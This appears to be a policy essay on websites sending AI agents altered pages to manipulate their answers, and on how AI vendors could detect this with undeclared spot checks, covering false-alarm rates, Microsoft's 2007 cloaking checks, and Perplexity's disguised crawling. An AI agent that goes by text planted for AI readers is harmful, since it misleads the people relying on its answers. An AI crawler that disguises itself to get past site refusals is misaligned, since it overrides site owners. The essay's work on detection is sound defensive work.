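Even an unrecognised check can fail if the comparison is too coarse. Chen and colleagues' method would usually miss a single changed interest rate. A vendor can run a much narrower test because it knows what its agent told the saver. If the answer quoted 4.9%, the vendor can look for that figure on the ordinary page instead of comparing all the text.

### False alarms on 100,000 sites

Pages also differ for innocent reasons, and a penalty large enough to deter cheating would be very unfair to an honest site. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a simple comparison flagged 7.2% of sites when both requests came from the same kind of browser, while their calibrated method flagged 0.9%. At those rates, checking 100,000 honest sites would produce 7,200 false alarms with the simple comparison and 900 with the calibrated method.

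Suppose 100 of the 100,000 sites are manipulating agents. That is close to the share of sites where Chen and colleagues found text meant for AI systems and not sent to browsers. Fetching the flagged pages again a few days later removes most of the remaining false alarms. Only 5 of the 41 pages the calibrated method had flagged by chance were flagged again, compared with 90% of the alterations for AI names.

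| Test | Honest sites flagged | Manipulative sites flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any difference in the text | 7,193 | 100 | 1% |
| Calibrated comparison | 899 | 97 | 10% |
| Calibrated, then repeated days later | 110 | 87 | 44% |

Even after the repeat, more than half of the accused sites would be innocent. The figures are also rough, because the 5 out of 41 comes from a small sample of pages rather than sites, and the 97% detection rate comes from pages the researchers altered themselves.

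Repeated checks make false alarms more likely for popular sites. A vendor that checks one visit in 1,000 would check a site with 10,000 visits ten times. If each check had an independent 0.9% chance of a false alarm, an honest site would have about a 9% chance of at least one. The vendor therefore shouldn't punish a site for a single flag. Requiring a second flag would weaken deterrence only slightly. If 90% of real alterations turn up again, the threshold rises from 2,000 to about 2,200.

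A second ordinary fetch is also worth making. Without it, Chen and colleagues' detection rate on their test pages fell from 97% to 77%.

Better statistics won't stop the method from flagging the largest group of innocent sites, which send agents something different on purpose. At the rate measured for ChatGPT-User, the calibrated method would flag 4,600 of 100,000 sites, only about 900 of them by chance. Most of the rest would be sending a shorter or simpler page that misleads nobody, and would do so again on the second visit. Someone has to read the differences and decide which ones matter before the vendor imposes a serious penalty.

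### Microsoft's checks in 2007

Microsoft's undeclared checks on live websites illustrate several of these difficulties. In August 2007, site owners noticed visits from Microsoft's addresses that seemed to come from people searching for adult or pharmaceutical terms. Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Live Search's Strange Spam-Like Referrals Are Official Tests* (2007) reported in September that a Microsoft representative had confirmed the visits were a "quality check". He asked site owners not to block them, because doing so could keep a site out of Live Search, which later became Bing.

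Microsoft explained in December that the undeclared checks were meant to detect cloaking. A program that didn't identify itself as Microsoft's crawler, MSNbot, fetched pages and compared them with the copies MSNbot had received. The program made its visits look like clicks from a search result, probably because cloaking sites often show their deceptive page only to people who come from a search engine.

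Microsoft's *Bing and cloaking detection* (2007) admits that the checks caused trouble for honest sites. The checking program downloaded advertisements, which distorted advertising reports. It also visited some sites often enough to skew their statistics and filled their logs with irrelevant search terms. Microsoft stopped it from loading the ads, reduced its traffic and chose more relevant search terms. Site owners had also complained that nobody answered their questions, so the company set up a forum.

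The checks were also easy to spot. A forum member quoted by Search Engine Roundtable pointed out that they came from Microsoft's own addresses, so a cloaking site could recognise them and send them any content. Search Engine Land's *Microsoft Reports That Issues With Their Live Search Cloaking Detection System Have Been Fixed* raised the same doubt. Microsoft replied that it had measured a significant fall in spam since its autumn update. But the update included other tools, so the fall doesn't show that the undeclared checks worked.

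When fake search visits appeared again, Microsoft turned off the feature that caused them while it worked on a fix, according to Search Engine Roundtable. The company didn't say whether the feature was meant to detect cloaking.

### What Google and AI vendors have said

Google has acknowledged checking for cloaking but has said less about how. According to Search Engine Land, Matt Cutts, who led Google's work against web spam, said the company checked both algorithmically and manually. In *A quick word about cloaking*, Cutts describes manually checking a webmasters' forum that had been showing visitors a registration page. He searched for a phrase, clicked the top result and confirmed that the site served him the same page it had served Google's crawler. This was a simple undeclared spot check, and the site could hardly object to it because he had only opened a public page in a browser.

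Google's policies still mention automated detection and human review, but don't explain whether the automated checks visit sites undeclared. According to its documentation, Google's crawlers identify themselves by name, IP address and reverse DNS. Google's researchers used disguised visitors for *Cloak of Visibility*, but that doesn't establish whether the company does so routinely.

Search Engine Roundtable's *Google May Be Using Generic & Undocumented Google Crawler* (2025) describes reports of an unlisted crawler that called itself simply "Google". Some of its addresses weren't on Google's lists, so it may have been an impostor, and Google didn't reply to a question about it. Even if it was Google's, it would be poorly suited to undeclared spot checks because sites could recognize it by its name.

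No AI vendor appears to have said publicly that it makes undeclared spot checks. Perplexity comes closest. It blocked Time's ads aimed at AI agents and threatened to lower publishers' trust scores, but only after Digiday had reported on the ads. Steven Liss, who runs an AI advertising company, told Digiday that Perplexity might have instructed its agents to ignore advertising on Time's site. Doing so would not require comparing the page served to agents with the ordinary one.

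### Who could check

A checker needs both copies of the page and some way to make the site care about the result.

| Checker | Source of the agent's copy | Source of the ordinary copy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Its agents' normal visits | A browser on an unconnected network | Commercial ties to some sites |
| User's browser | A summary from the vendor | The user's own visit | Few people open the sources |
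| Researcher | The vendor, for verified agents | The researcher's own connection | Can only publish the results |
| Regulator | The vendor's records | The regulator's own connection | Slow, and limited to one country |

Vendors are in the best position to start spot checks. Chen and colleagues recommend that companies that answer questions from web pages also fetch those pages as a browser and flag any text found only in the agent's copy. But a vendor may be reluctant to punish a site that licenses content to it, as Time does to Perplexity. Small vendors also have little power, because a bank would hardly notice being excluded by one. They could share an independent auditor and agree to act on its findings together, which would increase the number of checks and the penalty for failing one.

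Invernizzi and colleagues propose having users' browsers check whether a page matches what the crawler saw. In their design for search, the search engine attaches a short digest of the crawled page to each result. When someone clicks a result, their browser compares the page it receives with the digest. If the two don't match, the browser can warn the user or report the mismatch anonymously to the search engine.

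An AI vendor could attach the same kind of digest to the sources beneath an answer. The bank could not recognise these checks, because a real customer makes the visit. If people opened a source after one answer in 100, and a tenth of them took part, the vendor would check one visit in 1,000 without sending any extra requests. This is the rate used in the examples above.

The design has several problems. A news page may change between the agent's visit and the user's, so the vendor would have to fetch it again before acting on a report. A page that greets a logged-in customer by name will never match the agent's copy, and reporting it carelessly could leak private information. Someone could also send false reports to get a rival removed. To counter this, Invernizzi and colleagues suggest majority voting, which works for a large bank's page with many visitors but not for a page that two people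 open in a month.

Regulators have powers that the other checkers lack. The FTC has ordered companies to explain their pricing tools, so it could presumably demand a vendor's saved copies and compare them with what it sees on the site. A regulator's finding could also lead to a fine, which would threaten even a small lender that receives few visits from agents.

### From a warning to exclusion

The mildest response is to ignore the altered copy and answer from the ordinary one. That protects the saver but doesn't deter the bank, which ends up no worse off than if it had never altered the page. A vendor could also warn the user that the bank had sent the user's agent a different page. The bank would then lose some customers but stay in the comparison.

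Search engines penalize sites by ranking them lower or removing them. AI vendors can similarly give a site's claims less weight or leave it out of answers. Removal is the strongest penalty a vendor has, but it also harms the saver, who gets a comparison of four banks instead of five. Liss thinks penalties could also lead publishers to block Perplexity's crawlers in return. A large vendor can probably withstand that better than a start-up.

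Any of these penalties needs a way to correct mistakes. In 2007, Microsoft let sites request a manual review and apply for readmission after removal. It also said that blocking its undeclared program might count against a site. AI vendors should be more lenient, because so many sites now refuse unfamiliar programs automatically. If a site refuses the checker, the vendor has no ordinary copy to compare, so it can't tell whether the site is cloaking.

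### Undeclared checks and the duty to identify

A vendor that makes undeclared visits breaks the norm that Web Bot Auth and the CDNs are trying to establish. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots for disguising its requests, as Corral and colleagues reported. Cloudflare has since begun to score approved bots. Rijo (2026), in *DeepSeek sets a $0.75 web search price as Cloudflare grades bots*, reports that the scores initially depend on whether a bot obeys robots.txt and slows down when a site needs it to. A vendor whose checks looked like stealth crawling could lose access for all its declared agents.

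Cloudflare accused Perplexity of using a disguised program to fetch pages after sites had refused the declared one. A spot check differs because it fetches a page that the site has already given to the vendor's agent, so the vendor doesn't use the disguise to get past a refusal. Microsoft's program followed a similar principle, because it obeyed the robots.txt rules that MSNbot had fetched.

The difference is smaller when a site deliberately withholds part of a page from agents. If a publisher left its survey data out of the agent's copy, for example, the vendor would still get the data from the ordinary copy. To avoid bypassing the publisher's choice, the vendor would have to use the ordinary copy only for the comparison and then delete it. The publisher would have to trust the vendor to do this, unless an independent auditor held the copies and told the vendor only whether they matched.

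Sites would have less reason to object if vendors strictly limited the checks. At one check per 1,000 agent visits, a site with 10,000 visits from agents would receive about 20 extra page loads, far too few to distort its statistics as Microsoft's program did. Checks should cover only public pages, and the checker shouldn't log in, put anything in a basket or solve a CAPTCHA. Chen and colleagues kept to similar limits, sending at most one request every two seconds to any site.

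Vendors have good reason to announce that they run spot checks, since a secret programme can't deter anyone, but they could leave individual visits unannounced. Google set a useful precedent in *Introducing a new spam policy for "back button hijacking"* (2026), when it gave sites two months to comply before enforcing a new rule. A vendor could likewise publish its definition of a misleading difference and its approximate rate of checks, then wait before penalising sites.

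Afterwards, the vendor could tell each site which pages it had checked and when, so the site could correct its visitor counts. Chen and colleagues notify affected sites at least 90 days before releasing their data. The vendor should leave out the network addresses it used, because they would otherwise soon appear on lists like those sold to search cloakers. It could still prove the record was complete by publishing a hash of each day's log at the time and the log itself later. Any undeclared visit that someone traced to the vendor but couldn't find in the log would then count as stealth crawling.
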